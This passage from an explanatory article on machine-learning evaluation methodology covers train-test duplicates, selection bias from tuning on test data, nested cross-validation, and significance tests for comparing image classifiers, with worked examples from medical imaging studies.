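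One popular collection of brain MRI images was assembled from several older datasets. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) found that 460 of its 1,600 official test images (28.8%) are nearly identical to a training image. They trained nine kinds of network on the official training images and tested them with and without those 460. Surprisingly, removing the 460 images raised balanced accuracy by 0.9 points on average instead of lowering it. For every network that scored above 90%, the change was 0.3 points or less.

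Vangala and colleagues suggest that the duplicated images may be harder than the rest, or that 12 passes through heavily altered training images were too few for the networks to memorise them. The result doesn't show that the remaining scores are sound. Of the 201 test images the researchers could trace to a source with patient numbers, 192 came from patients who also had other slices in the training set. The images with and without tumours also came from different sources. A simple classifier given only properties of the image file, such as size and dimensions, distinguished the two groups with a balanced accuracy of 95.9%, and splitting by patient wouldn't remove that difference between the files.

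### Near-duplicates in CIFAR

Image datasets collected from the web often contain the same photograph twice, with different cropping or colours. In *Do we train on test data?*, Barz and Denzler searched for such copies in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a dataset of the same size with 100 classes. A network found the most similar training image for every test image, and a person inspected the pairs, starting with the closest. Barz and Denzler counted exact copies, different versions of one photograph, and pictures whose differences are visible only at a second glance.

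| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Test images with a duplicate in the training set | 286 | 891 |
| Duplicates within the test set | 39 | 104 |
| Total, as a share of the test set | 3.3% | 10% |
| Average rise in error after replacement | 0.41 points | 2.73 points |

Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new images from the same source and called the cleaned datasets ciFAIR. Error rose for all six networks they tested. The networks' ranking stayed the same on CIFAR-100, and only two nearly tied networks swapped places on CIFAR-10. Brigato and colleagues used one of the ciFAIR datasets in their benchmark.

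The ResNet-110 network misclassified 26% of all CIFAR-100 test images but only 2.9% of those with a duplicate in the training set. Replacing the duplicates with new images raised its error by 3.2 points. The increase would have been about 2.3 points if the new images had been as hard as the other test images. The new images were therefore probably somewhat harder, so the averages in the table probably overstate the effect of the duplicates slightly.

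Cross-validation doesn't keep duplicates of test images out of the training set. If a dataset contains a photograph twice, then when one copy is tested, the other is in the training set 80% of the time with five folds and every time with leave-one-out. A researcher has to find the copies before splitting and either delete them or keep them together on the same side of each split.

Automatic searches for duplicates need checking. Vangala and colleagues tried a common method that reduces each image to a short code. It flagged 93% of the test images in a set of chest X-rays that contained no duplicates, because all chest X-rays look broadly alike. Comparing small versions of the images pixel by pixel worked better. Removing exact duplicates is also no substitute for grouping. It would have left the 3,064 brain slices unchanged, because Li and Oluwadare found no exact duplicates among them.

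### The best of 20 equal settings

The second mistake can occur even if every image is independent. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes networks with 20 different settings, tests each on the same 200 images and reports the highest accuracy. Suppose also that the settings make no difference, so all 20 networks have a true accuracy of 90%. Each score has a standard error of 2.1 points.

If the scores were independent, the chance that all 20 fall below a certain level would be the chance for one score raised to the 20th power. That is 50% when each score has a 96.6% chance of falling below the level, which for a normal distribution is 1.8 standard errors above the true accuracy. On average, the highest score is slightly further above the true accuracy, by 1.87 standard errors, or 4.0 points. The researcher would report about 94% for a network that is no better than the other 19.

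Networks tested on the same images share some errors, which makes their scores more alike. If any two networks share half their errors, as in the earlier example with 50 networks, the inflation is 3.0 points. The table gives the inflation for other numbers of settings under the same assumption.

| Settings tried | Fixed split, 200 test images | Cross-validation, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 points | 0.4 points |
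| 5 | 1.8 points | 0.8 points |
| 20 | 3.0 points | 1.3 points |
| 100 | 4.0 points | 1.8 points |

Using ten folds instead of five would not reduce the inflation further, because cross-validation tests on the same 1,000 images either way. In practice, some settings are better than others, and luck matters less when one is clearly the best.

Choosing the random seed with the best test score also inflates reported accuracy. Given how much the scores of Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks varied on 10,000 test images, the best of 20 seeds would score about 0.3 points above the average, almost entirely through luck. On 200 test images of the same kind, luck would add about 1.9 points. In the lung ultrasound study by Dadhirao and colleagues, the best of 91 combinations scored 0.74 points higher on the test images used to select it than in cross-validation.

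Reporting the highest test accuracy reached during training is a milder form of the same mistake. The network changes little from one pass through the data to the next, so 50 passes offer fewer chances for a lucky score than 50 separate networks. The mistake also happens more slowly when many teams reuse a public test set.

### Validation images inside each training part

To avoid the problem, the researcher makes every choice using validation images taken from the training part. In the running example, the researcher could split the 800 training images into 640 for training and 160 for validation. The researcher trains a network with each of the 20 settings on the 640 and picks the setting that does best on the 160. The researcher then retrains with that setting on all 800 and tests the resulting network once on the 200 test images.

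The selected setting's validation accuracy is still inflated, but its test accuracy is not. With 160 validation images and 20 equally accurate settings that share errors as before, the inflation is about 3.3 points.

The same rule covers every step that uses the data. Tampu and colleagues note that if a researcher rescales the images by their average brightness, that average must come from the training images alone. Altered copies of one image can also end up in both the training and test sets, as happened with the lung ultrasound frames. The safest way to prevent this is to split the original images first and make copies only for training. Groups must also stay together when the training images are split for validation, or tuning will favour settings that help the network memorise patients.

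Each round of cross-validation needs its own validation images. Jahan and colleagues chose a learning rate (how much the weights change at each step) for each pretrained network using 23 objects held out from the first round's training folds. This left the first round's test fold untouched, but they used the same learning rates in all five rounds, so the objects used for this choice became test objects in later rounds. They compared only three learning rates per network, so the effect is probably small.

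### Nested cross-validation

A common shortcut is to run cross-validation once for each setting, pick the setting with the highest average and report that average. Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, call this flat cross-validation. The reported score is too high because it comes from the same folds used to pick the setting. In the example with 20 equal settings, it is too high by 1.3 points. *UPI-Net* (2019), a study of placental ultrasound, notes that the shortcut is common with small medical datasets.

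Nested cross-validation for tuning, which is not the scheme of the same name by Bates and colleagues, separates the two tasks. With five outer and five inner folds, the steps are:

1. Set one outer fold of 200 images aside for testing.
2. Divide the other 800 into five inner folds of 160, and run cross-validation on them for every setting.
3. Train a network on all 800 images with the setting that had the highest inner average, and test it on the 200.
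4. Repeat with each outer fold set aside in turn, and average the five test accuracies.

The chosen settings may differ across the five rounds, so the average accuracy reflects the learning procedure rather than any single setting. To produce a final network, the researcher runs the search once more on all 1,000 images.

The drawback of nested cross-validation is the number of training runs. *Three-Class Emotion Classification for Audiovisual Scenes Based on Ensemble Learning Scheme* (2025) gives this number as K₁ × K₂ × N for K₁ outer folds, K₂ inner folds and N settings. That paper used the method for only five of its nine classifiers because of limited computing power.

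| Procedure, with 20 settings | Networks trained | Separate images for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed split with a validation set | 21 | Yes |
| Flat 5-fold cross-validation | 100 | No |
| 5-fold cross-validation, one validation set per round | 105 | Yes |
| Nested cross-validation, five outer and five inner folds | 505 | Yes |

The counts include networks retrained for testing. The design in the third row trains hardly more networks than the flat version and has no selection bias. *UPI-Net* used a design of this kind, with ten outer folds and a single validation set in each. The weakness of this design is that accuracy on 160 validation images is a noisy measure, so the search may choose a slightly worse setting and the test accuracy will then be slightly lower. *EMFE* used the design that needs more computation, with 20 outer folds and a 15-step search in each, and kept each patient's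 images together in both the outer and the inner folds.

Nested cross-validation matters more for reporting a method's accuracy than for choosing the method. Wainer and Cawley compared flat and nested cross-validation for 12 learning algorithms on 115 two-class datasets. Flat cross-validation gave biased scores, but it generally selected an algorithm about as good as the one nested cross-validation selected, as long as the algorithms had few settings to tune. Fine-tuned networks often have many settings, so the finding may not apply to them.

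*On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (2026) compared tuning by cross-validation with tuning on a single validation set, using small medical image datasets. The final networks did about equally well on the test images. Cross-validation required extra training runs, but the accuracy it estimated during tuning was considerably closer to the later test accuracy.

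## Deciding whether one model beats another

A researcher who keeps the test images out of training and tuning can still draw the wrong conclusion when comparing two models, because both accuracies are noisy. Suppose the network in the running example averages 90.2% in 5-fold cross-validation and a new network averages 91.6%. The 1.4-point gap looks like noise because it is smaller than the first network's fold spread of 1.5 points, but the researcher has to compare the two networks fold by fold to find out.

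### Scoring both models on the same splits

Easy test images raise the scores of both networks, as the first hazelnut split did for all 17 methods. Subtracting one network's accuracy from the other's removes this shared noise. If A and B are the two accuracies on one fold, then:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive when the networks share a fold, and it tends to be larger when they also share training images. It is about zero when each network has its own random split of its own images.

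| Fold | First network | New network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.5% | 91.0% | 1.5 points |
| 2 | 92.0% | 94.0% | 2.0 points |
| 3 | 88.0% | 88.5% | 0.5 points |
| 4 | 91.0% | 93.0% | 2.0 points |
| 5 | 90.5% | 91.5% | 1.0 points |
| Average | 90.2% | 91.6% | 1.4 points |
| Standard deviation | 1.5 points | 2.1 points | 0.65 points |

A paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error. The ordinary standard error, 0.65/√5 or 0.29 points, is too small because the folds are not independent. The Nadeau-Bengio correction raises it to 0.65 × √0.45, or 0.44 points. The ratio is 1.4/0.44, or 3.2, which gives a p-value of 0.03. This is the chance of a gap at least this large if the two networks were equally good. Researchers usually call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05, which requires a ratio above 2.78 with five folds. The 95% interval for the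 gap runs from 0.2 to 2.6 points.

A reader who saw only "90.2% ± 1.5%" and "91.6% ± 2.1%" would have to treat the scores as independent. The corrected standard error of the gap would then be 1.7 points, and the 1.4-point gap would not look like evidence that one model is better.

The result is fragile, though. If the new network had misclassified three more images in the third fold, the average difference would fall to 1.1 points, the standard deviation of the differences would rise to 1.2, and the p-value would be 0.26.

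Differences this steady are also unusual. Two networks that are each 90% accurate and share half their errors disagree on 10% of the images. On folds of 200 images, the difference between their accuracies has a typical standard deviation of 2.2 points, so the gap must reach 4.2 points to be significant under the corrected test. Pairing helps most when the two networks make nearly the same mistakes, as two versions of one network might.

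### McNemar's test on 200 images

A fixed split gives only one difference, so there is no spread to calculate. McNemar's test uses the individual images instead. It ignores the images that both networks classify correctly and those that both misclassify, because they don't help to tell the networks apart. Let b be the number of images that only the first network classifies correctly, and c the number that only the second does. If the networks are equally accurate, each disagreement is like a coin toss, and the p-value is the chance of a result at least as lopsided as b against c. With more than a handful of disagreements, an approximation gives nearly the same answer. The difference is significant if:

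(|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c) > 3.84

On 200 test images, a 2-point gap between two networks is a difference of four images. The evidence that one network is better is strongest when the two disagree on only four images and it gets all four right. If each disagreement were equally likely to favour either network, all four would favour the same one 12.5% of the time. A 2-point gap on 200 images can therefore never be significant. The table gives the smallest gap that can be significant.

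| Images on which the networks disagree | Least lopsided significant result | Gap in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 against 0 | 3 points |
| 10 | 9 against 1 | 4 points |
| 20 | 15 against 5 | 5 points |
| 30 | 21 against 9 | 6 points |
| 40 | 27 against 13 | 7 points |

Two networks with 90% accuracy that share half their errors should disagree on about 10% of test images, or 20 in a set of 200. At that rate, a measured gap of 2 points becomes significant at about 1,060 images. If the networks disagree on only 4% of the images, about 480 are enough. Both figures apply when the measured gap is exactly 2 points. An 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2 points requires about 2,000 images when the networks disagree on 10% of them.

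### Dietterich's five tests

Much of the later work on this problem goes back to Dietterich (1998), *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*. Dietterich examined five statistical tests for deciding which of two learning algorithms produces more accurate classifiers when the researcher has only a small dataset. To check the tests, Dietterich simulated pairs of algorithms with the same overall error rate. Each algorithm was better on a different half of the population, so a test set with slightly too many cases from one half would favour the algorithm that was better on that half. A good test should rarely find a significant difference between such a pair.

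| Test | Data it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of two proportions | One split, treating the two accuracies as independent | Too many false positives in some cases, should never be used |
| t-test on random splits | Several random splits of the same data | Too many false positives, should never be used |
| t-test on 10-fold cross-validation | Ten folds | Somewhat too many false positives, but best at detecting real differences |
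| McNemar's test | One split | Few false positives |
| 5×2 test | Five rounds of 2-fold cross-validation | Acceptable, slightly better than McNemar's test at detecting real differences |

Dietterich names two weaknesses of McNemar's test. It uses only one training set, so it doesn't measure how much the result would change with other training images or another random seed. It also compares the algorithms after training on part of the data, and their ranking might change after training on all of it. Strictly, the test compares two trained models, and researchers have to assume that the result also holds for the learning procedures that produced them.

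Dietterich designed the 5×2 test to include the variation from training. In each of five rounds, the researcher splits the data into halves, trains both algorithms on each half and tests them on the other. This gives two differences per round, d₁ and d₂, and a variance for the round, s² = (d₁ − d̄)² + (d₂ − d̄)², where d̄ is their average. The test statistic is d₁ from the first round divided by the square root of the average of the five variances. The result is significant if the statistic exceeds 2.57.

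The test uses only one of the ten differences in the numerator because Dietterich had found that the average over folds was occasionally very inaccurate, which produced the false positives. The average was inaccurate because the results of different folds are correlated. A drawback of halving the data is that each network trains on only 500 of 1,000 images.

Dietterich recommended McNemar's test for algorithms that researchers can run only once and the 5×2 test for those they can run ten times. Raschka gives similar advice and also recommends McNemar's test for large datasets.

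### ResNet-50 and VGG16 on heart sounds

A recent study shows how two networks can swap ranks between a single split and cross-validation. In *An empirical comparison of deep CNN architectures for heart sound classification*, Al Tawil, Bin Sheeha and Aburub (2026) trained five networks to tell normal from abnormal heart sounds. They turned each recording into a spectrogram, a 64-by-128-pixel image of how strong each frequency is at each moment, and trained the networks on these images. After removing 301 duplicates, they had 3,240 recordings, 665 of them abnormal. They kept all of a patient's recordings in the same part of the split and tested on 486 recordings.

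| Network | Single split | 5-fold cross-validation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 93.4% | 90.9% ± 1.1% | −2.5 points |
| VGG16 | 92.4% | 91.9% ± 1.6% | −0.4 points |
| AlexNet | 91.4% | 90.3% ± 0.9% | −1.0 points |
| LeNet5 | 90.3% | 88.9% ± 0.4% | −1.5 points |
| LSTM-CNN | 89.5% | 88.0% ± 1.2% | −1.5 points |

On the single split, ResNet-50 classified five more recordings correctly than VGG16. In cross-validation, VGG16 was ahead by 1.0 point. Al Tawil and colleagues therefore "no longer claim a single best architecture" and call the two jointly strongest. But their comparison with earlier studies still uses ResNet-50's 93.4%.

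All five accuracies fell in cross-validation, probably in part because Al Tawil and colleagues had trained each network with five learning rates on the single split and reported the highest accuracy on the test recordings. ResNet-50 scored 93.4% with one rate and between 88% and 90% with the other four. VGG16 scored between 92.0% and 92.4% with four of its five rates, so its result depended less on luck. In a later experiment on the same test recordings, a pretrained ResNet-50 with the same kind of data augmentation scored 90.1%, classifying 16 fewer recordings correctly.

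McNemar's test showed no significant difference between the two networks (p = 0.31). They disagreed on 24 recordings, with nine correct only for ResNet-50 and 15 correct only for VGG16. Significance would have required a split of 18 to 6. These counts give VGG16 a lead of six recordings, but the reported accuracies give ResNet-50 a lead of five on the same test set. Swapping the counts would not resolve the discrepancy, because ResNet-50 would then lead by six. At least one of the tested networks probably came from a different training run. Even so, a lead of five with roughly as many disagreements would not be significant either.

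Al Tawil and colleagues also point out that the gap in cross-validation is within one standard deviation. But for the reason given in the five-fold example above, the relevant standard deviation is that of the five differences, which the paper doesn't report. Based on the two fold spreads, it could be anything from 0.5 points, if the networks' accuracies rose and fell together, to 2.7 points, if they moved in opposite directions. The corrected 95% interval for the 1.0-point gap would then be between ± 0.9 and ± 5.0 points, so VGG16's lead would be significant only if the accuracies moved almost exactly together.

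### How folds and repetitions change the verdict

Researchers can choose the number of folds, K, and the number of times to repeat cross-validation, M, and both choices affect whether a difference counts as significant. The next table shows this for two networks that are each about 90% accurate on 1,000 test images and disagree on 10% of them. We assume that the differences vary between folds only because of test-set noise.

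| Folds | Repetitions | Gap needed, ordinary t-test | Gap needed, corrected t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 12.7 points | 22.0 points |
| 5 | 1 | 2.8 points | 4.2 points |
| 10 | 1 | 2.3 points | 3.3 points |
| 50 | 1 | 2.0 points | 2.9 points |
| 5 | 10 | 0.6 points | 2.3 points |
| 50 | 10 | 0.6 points | 2.1 points |

The ordinary t-test treats every repetition as new data, so with enough repetitions any gap becomes significant. The corrected test doesn't, but the gap it requires also shrinks as the number of scores grows. This is partly justified, because repetition makes the average steadier, and two scores are hardly enough to estimate a spread, so a very large gap is needed under the t-distribution. Even so, a researcher with a gap of 2.5 points could report it as significant or not depending on the setup.

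In *Statistical variability in comparing accuracy of neuroimaging based classification models* (Scientific Reports, August 2025), Jafrasteh, Adeli and colleagues measured the effect on brain-imaging data. The data were tables of measurements from scans, such as the thickness of the cortex. The three tasks were recognising Alzheimer's disease (444 people), autism (600 people) and the sex of a child (1,000 children).

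They wanted two classifiers with no built-in advantage over each other, and made them like this:

1. Draw a vector of random numbers, one for each measurement.
2. In each round of cross-validation, train a logistic regression, which gives each measurement a weight.
3. Add the random vector to the weights to make one classifier, and subtract it to make the other.
4. Test both on the held-out fold.
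5. After all K × M rounds, compare the two sets of accuracies with a significance test.

Jafrasteh and colleagues did this 100 times for each combination of K (2 to 50 folds) and M (1 to 10 repetitions) and counted how often the p-value was below 0.05. With the ordinary t-test on the children's scans, raising M from 1 to 10 increased the share of significant results by 49 percentage points, averaged over K. Raising K from 2 to 50 increased it by 7 points, averaged over M. The corrected t-test gave fewer significant results, but their share was still highest when K and M were both large. The pattern was similar for a small neural network.

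Some of these significant results may reflect real differences in accuracy. The same random vector changed the classifier in every round, and that vector could by chance have made one of the two classifiers more accurate. A test would be more likely to detect such a difference with more rounds. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a test's result depends on K and M than of how often the tests are wrong.

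McNemar's test and DeLong's test, which compares two AUCs measured on the same cases, depended less on the number of folds, K. Both use the pooled predictions from one round of cross-validation, so the number of cases is the same whatever K is. Jafrasteh and colleagues suggest that researchers with a single dataset should at least use one of these two tests consistently.

They then compared five ordinary classifiers in pairs, using four tests and 25 combinations of K and M, which makes 100 comparisons per pair. On the children's scans, none of the ten pairs differed significantly in all 100, but almost every pair did in at least one. On the Alzheimer's data, some combinations gave significant differences even though the five average accuracies were all between 78% and 80%. This makes it easy for a researcher to p-hack, which means trying different analyses until one gives a p-value below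 0.05. A paper written this way would report only the final combination, which wouldn't look odd to reviewers because they see many different values of K and M.

### False positives when the models really are equal

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, measured false positives more directly. They drew a small dataset, made two copies and shuffled the same share of labels in each, choosing which labels to shuffle independently for each copy. The same algorithm should do equally well on average whichever copy it is trained on. They repeated this for 420 combinations of data, dataset size, noise and tuning method, with datasets of 100 to 2,000 cases. One of the four data sources was a collection of handwritten digit images.

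The ordinary paired t-test should have had a false positive rate of 5%. Its actual rate was about 19% with 10-fold cross-validation, and 77% with 30 repetitions. The corrected t-test did much better, but its false positive rate was clearly above 5% in 19% of the combinations with five folds and 44% of those with ten. In a second kind of simulation its rate stayed within 5%, so how well the corrected test works depends on the data.

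Zeng and colleagues also tried DeLong's test on pooled predictions from tabular data on forest types, where it had a 21% false positive rate with one round of 10-fold cross-validation. This weakens the case for the tests that depend less on K, since a test can give steady results as K changes and still find too many differences. *Block-regularized 5×2 Cross-validated McNemar's Test for Comparing Two Classification Algorithms* (2023) also advises against using McNemar's test on predictions pooled over folds. Neither test has this problem on a single split with independent test images.

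Zeng and colleagues examined 210 biomedical studies in journals with a high impact factor. The studies all compared models by running a statistical test on cross-validation results, and 97% of them mistakenly treated the folds as independent. Some of their findings may still be right, because a large difference would be significant with a better test too.

Zeng and colleagues' own test, SHARP, repeatedly halves the dataset as Nadeau and Bengio's conservative-Z does, but uses cross-validation within each half. The researcher can use the pairs of independent results to estimate the variance and the correlation between repetitions instead of assuming them. SHARP kept false positives near 5% and detected real differences 28 percentage points more often than the 5×2 test. But it compares the models at half the dataset's size, and Zeng and colleagues consider the corrected t-test a reasonable alternative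 when data are scarce.

### Unsupported claims in medical imaging

Many papers compare models without a significance test. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI*, examined 347 papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading medical imaging conference. Of these, 126 were about classification and the rest about segmentation (outlining structures in an image). More than 80% claimed that their method beat the others, but only 13% of the classification papers included a significance test. The median test set for classification had 500 images, and the best method's median lead over the runner-up was one percentage point.

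Christodoulou and colleagues then estimated the probability that the runner-up was actually at least as good. The calculation is close to McNemar's test and requires the number of images that only one method classified correctly. Papers rarely report this number, so the researchers assumed that both methods were right on 67% of the images, the median in their own experiments with five networks on 12 medical tasks. In the 43 classification papers for which they could do the calculation, the probability was above 5% in 86% of papers and above 30% in 58%. It can't exceed 50%, because the winner scored higher.

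The assumption is too pessimistic for accurate methods. If two methods score 90% and 89%, both must be right on at least 79% of the images, so the assumed 67% is impossible. Christodoulou and colleagues used the nearest possible value in such cases, here 79%, which implies that the methods never misclassify the same image. With 500 test images, the probability of a false claim is then about 31%. If the methods share about half their errors, which is more realistic, the probability is still about 25%. Christodoulou and colleagues' conclusion held when they repeated the calculation with other values.

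Christodoulou and colleagues estimate that establishing a one-point lead requires a test set of at least 4,000 images, eight times the median. This estimate accounts only for test-set noise. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) extends the calculation to include differences between random seeds, since two training runs of the same model can differ significantly. Christodoulou and colleagues had to exclude papers that used only cross-validation, so the figures cover only papers with a separate test set.

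### Finding the better model and proving it

Cross-validation is the better way to tell which of two models is more accurate. Besides ranking image networks, Eve and colleagues ranked three versions of ExtraTrees, with 2, 20 and 200 decision trees, on a simulated task where more trees are always better. Averaging over 10 splits recovered the correct order as reliably as a single split of a dataset about 11 times as large, and averaging over 100 splits was equivalent to a dataset 92 times as large. For estimating the score of a single ExtraTrees model, the gain from extra splits levelled off at the equivalent of a dataset about 5 times as large. Rankings probably gain so much more because the same cases are difficult for all three versions, and the effect of this shared difficulty cancels when their scores are compared.

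Proving that the leading model is better takes much more data than identifying it. A correct ranking requires only that the measured difference have the right sign, while a significant result requires a measured gap of about two standard errors. If the true gap is one standard error, the better model comes out ahead 84% of the time, but the difference is significant only 17% of the time. If the true gap is two standard errors, the better model comes out ahead 98% of the time, and the difference is significant 52% of the time. This is why Eve and colleagues could rank a network last in every run on 800 images and still detect its deficit in only about 30% of runs.

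If the test images in a single split come from different patients or objects, they are independent, and McNemar's test is valid for comparing the two trained networks. This is an advantage over cross-validation, where every test relies on some approximation. But a single split provides little test data, and Zeng and colleagues advise against using McNemar's test this way on small datasets because the result can depend heavily on the split.

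Testing on other datasets can help more than making further splits of the same one. With two to five datasets, Zeng and colleagues suggest testing the models on each and checking whether the same one tends to win. With six or more, a researcher can take the difference in accuracy on each dataset and apply a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size. Six is the minimum because winning on all five of five datasets gives a p-value of 0.06, while winning on all six of six gives 0.03, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

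## Choosing a protocol and reporting the result

Researchers should choose the protocol before they train the first network, because no significance test can correct for a bad split. Choosing early also removes the temptation to redraw a random split until the score looks good, which Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) compare to p-hacking in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*.

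### Six decisions

The order matters because each decision limits the ones after it.

1. Decide what the figure should estimate. It can describe one trained network or the learning procedure, and it can apply to new images, new patients or new hospitals. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, advise settling what will be new when the classifier is in use before choosing the number of folds, because repeated cross-validation can give a steady score for the wrong task. To estimate accuracy at a new hospital, the researcher has to leave out one whole hospital at a time. Three hospitals allow only three such tests.
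2. Look for an official split. If earlier papers used one, a new method needs a score on it. The researcher should also check it for duplicates and for patients who are in both parts.
3. Identify the groups. In one of Baygin and colleagues' examples, 600 short segments of brain-wave recordings from 30 people still count as 30 independent cases if the claim is about new people.
4. Work out how many test images and groups each part would hold, and what standard error that gives. If the error is larger than the differences that matter, a fixed split is not enough.
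5. Count the training runs. With N settings to try, a fixed split with validation images takes N + 1 runs, and k-fold cross-validation with one validation set per round takes k(N + 1). Nested cross-validation with K₁ outer and K₂ inner folds takes K₁(K₂N + 1).
6. Decide where tuning happens. It always belongs inside the training part, but the researcher can use a single validation set or inner folds. This changes the number of runs, so it makes sense to settle the last two decisions together.

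The next table applies these decisions to three datasets, with ten settings to try and an accuracy of about 90%. The standard errors cover only test-set noise. They are calculated with the binomial formula on all the tested images, and the first row is adjusted for groups.

| Dataset | Design | Training runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 images from 60 patients | Nested cross-validation, five outer and four inner folds | 5 × (4 × 10 + 1) = 205 | 2.6 points |
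| 1,500 images with an official split | Official split, plus 5-fold cross-validation with one validation set per round | 11 + 5 × 11 = 66 | 1.7 points (official), 0.8 points (cross-validation) |
| 5,000 images and a costly network | Tuning once, then 5-fold cross-validation with fixed settings | 10 + 5 = 15 | 0.4 points |

### 300 images from 60 patients

Suppose a dataset has five images per patient and no official split, and a researcher wants to know how well a method works on new patients. A fixed 80/20 split would test 12 of the 60 patients. If the results for two images of one patient have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error is 5.7 points, so the score could easily be 10 points off. 5-fold cross-validation tests every patient once, which reduces the standard error to 2.6 points. The researcher should therefore use it, keeping each patient's images in one fold and balancing the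 classes as well as possible.

A validation set of 12 patients would be as noisy as the test set, and so a poor guide for choosing among ten settings. Inner folds use all 48 training patients for that choice. Fine-tuning on 240 images is quick, so at two minutes each the 205 runs take about seven hours. Producing a final network from all 60 patients takes another 51 runs: 50 to choose the setting with five inner folds and one to train. If computing time remains, the researcher can reshuffle the patients and repeat the procedure until extra splits stop helping.

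*BCMM*, a 2026 study that predicts how breast cancer responds to treatment, kept all of a patient's MRI slices in the same fold. It used five stratified folds with no separate test set and pooled the predictions from all five rounds. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (2017) advises against calculating statistics on pooled test folds, because the images in each fold helped to train the networks tested on the other folds. This objection matters mainly for AUC and error bars, but it is safest to report each fold's score alongside the pooled result.

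### 1,500 images and an official split

Suppose the official split has 1,200 training and 300 test images, and several papers have reported results on it. The researcher chooses a setting using validation images taken from the training set, retrains on all 1,200 images and tests once on the 300 test images. This takes 11 runs and gives a score that readers can compare with those in earlier papers.

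The researcher then pools all 1,500 images and runs 5-fold cross-validation, tuning separately in each round. These networks also train on 1,200 images, so the amount of training data can't explain a difference between the two scores. With random folds, every round almost certainly trains on some of the official test images, so the researcher can't use any setting chosen during cross-validation for the official result.

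The researcher should also retrain at least one earlier method in the same way, which takes another 66 runs. The results should go in two columns, shown here with invented figures.

| Method | Official split, 300 test images | 5-fold cross-validation, 1,500 images |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, as published | 91.0% | Not available |
| Earlier method, retrained | 90.3% | 89.6% (fold spread 1.8 points) |
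| New method | 92.3% | 90.4% (fold spread 1.6 points) |

In a single column, the new method's 90.4% would seem worse than the published 91.0%, although the two figures come from different test images. In the official column, the new method leads the published result by four images, too few to be significant. The cross-validation column is more precise and shows a smaller lead of 0.8 points over the retrained method. If the two methods share half their errors, the lead would have to be about 3.4 points to be significant under the corrected t-test. The new method did slightly better both times, but neither result establishes a difference.

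Pooling the training and test images is a mistake if the official test images come from another hospital or camera, because cross-validation would then mix the two sources and no longer test on an unfamiliar one. The researcher can instead cross-validate within the 1,200 training images, but each network then trains on only 960.

### 5,000 images and a costly network

Suppose one training run takes a day and there are ten settings to compare. 5-fold cross-validation with a validation set in each round takes 55 days, and nested cross-validation with five inner folds takes 255. A fixed split with 1,000 test images takes 11 days, and its accuracy estimate has a standard error of 0.9 points.

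Collins and colleagues accept a fixed split for deep networks that take too much computation to train repeatedly, but they strongly recommend very large training and test sets. Christodoulou and colleagues estimated that establishing a one-point lead requires at least 4,000 test images, so a thousand are too few.

With four more days of training, the researcher can use five-fold cross-validation to test on all 5,000 images, which reduces the standard error to 0.4 points, a large improvement. The researcher first sets one fold aside, takes 500 validation images from the other 4,000 and uses them to compare the ten settings. The best setting, including the number of passes through the data, then stays fixed for all five rounds.

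The design has a small leak, because the 500 validation images become test images in later rounds. If the ten settings are equally good and the networks share half their errors, the chosen setting's score on those 500 images is about 1.5 points too high. Those images make up a tenth of the test images, so the final average is at most about 0.15 points too high. The researcher should mention this in the paper, but the error is worth accepting to save 40 days of computing.

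A single validation set is also easier to justify here than with 300 images. *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers* reports that cross-validation's advantage during tuning shrinks as the dataset grows. In the same experiments, keeping one validation set throughout tended to give more accurate estimates than redrawing it, though the evidence was less consistent.

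### A forensic study that reshuffled its data 21 times

Vergeer (2026), in *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science*, stopped using a single held-out test set after seeing how much the results depended on it. The study, from the Netherlands Forensic Institute, uses chemical measurements instead of images. A model estimates how strongly the measurements of two glass fragments support the conclusion that they came from the same pane. The dataset covers 1,053 panes with two measurements each.

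Vergeer started from a textbook protocol for small datasets, which holds out one random test set and runs repeated k-fold cross-validation on the rest. This makes model selection more stable, but the final score still comes from that one test set. Vergeer found that the score was "strongly dependent" on which data it contained.

The replacement protocol shuffles the whole dataset and divides it into 351 panes each for training, validation and testing, keeping both measurements of a pane in the same part. Vergeer did this 21 times, trained a new model each time and reported the average and spread of the scores. The number 21 was arbitrary, chosen so that an experiment would finish overnight.

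A score of 0 is perfect, and a score of 1 is no better than having no evidence. The basic network averaged 0.22 on the test data, and twice the standard error was 0.16. This implies a standard deviation of about 0.37 between runs, which is larger than the average, so a single split would have given a very unreliable estimate. The best network averaged 0.034, compared with 0.022 for the institute's existing system. In the run with the median validation score, however, the best network's test score was 0.022. A researcher with only that split could have concluded that the network matched the existing system.

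Vergeer's error bars treat the 21 runs as independent, although they all reuse the same 1,053 panes. The Nadeau-Bengio correction would make the error bars three to five times as wide, depending on whether the validation panes count as training data. The difference between 0.034 and 0.022 could then be due to chance, unless the two systems' scores rise and fall together.

Vergeer kept no overall test set because the aim was to learn how well the method works on small datasets, not to deploy a model. A laboratory that wanted to use one of the 21 networks in casework would need to test it on new glass.

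### Where published guidance disagrees

Collins and colleagues generally advise against random splits and recommend k-fold cross-validation or bootstrapping on all the data. *Best Practices and Scoring System on Reviewing A.I.-based Medical Imaging Papers* (Kline, Kitamura and colleagues, 2022) also recommends k-fold cross-validation for small datasets, because estimates from a single split vary a lot.

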